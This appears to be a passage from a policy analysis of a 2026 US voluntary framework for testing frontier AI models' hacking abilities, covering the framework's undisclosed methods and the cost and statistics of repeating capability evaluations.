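The US voluntary testing framework comes from the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order calls for classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out any mandatory licence.

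*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 4 that the White House had completed the testing framework. The government had not disclosed the thresholds, testing method or reporting procedures, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework requires repeated runs or any particular level of elicitation. If the government gives every model the same tests in the same setup, its results will be comparable across models, but other evaluators won't be able to repeat the tests.

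### What it costs

Repeating a hacking test is fairly cheap. A set of 71 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $3,550 for each model and setup at AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, or $21,300 at its maximum of $60.

Precise comparisons cost much more. When A is 0.1, detecting a five-point difference between two setups takes about 640 attempts per setup, which cost $6,400. Detecting a two-point difference takes 4,000 attempts per setup, which cost $40,000.

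These figures leave out most of the work. Evaluators also have to write the tasks, tune the scaffold, read transcripts and repeat attempts that crashed. If an engineer costs $5,000 a week, two to three weeks of tuning would cost $10,000 to $15,000, roughly three to four times as much as the 355 attempts. Longer tests such as Zero Energy also cost more to build and run. Trials with human participants need new people each time.

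The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice for evaluators with little money. Such an evaluator also has to decide whether to spend the same $3,550 on running one setup five times or five setups once each. If the setups' true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the earlier example, the highest-scoring of the five would on average be about 3.4 points better than a typical setup, but luck would make it look 6.4 points better. Running that setup once more, for another $710, would give a score not inflated by that luck.
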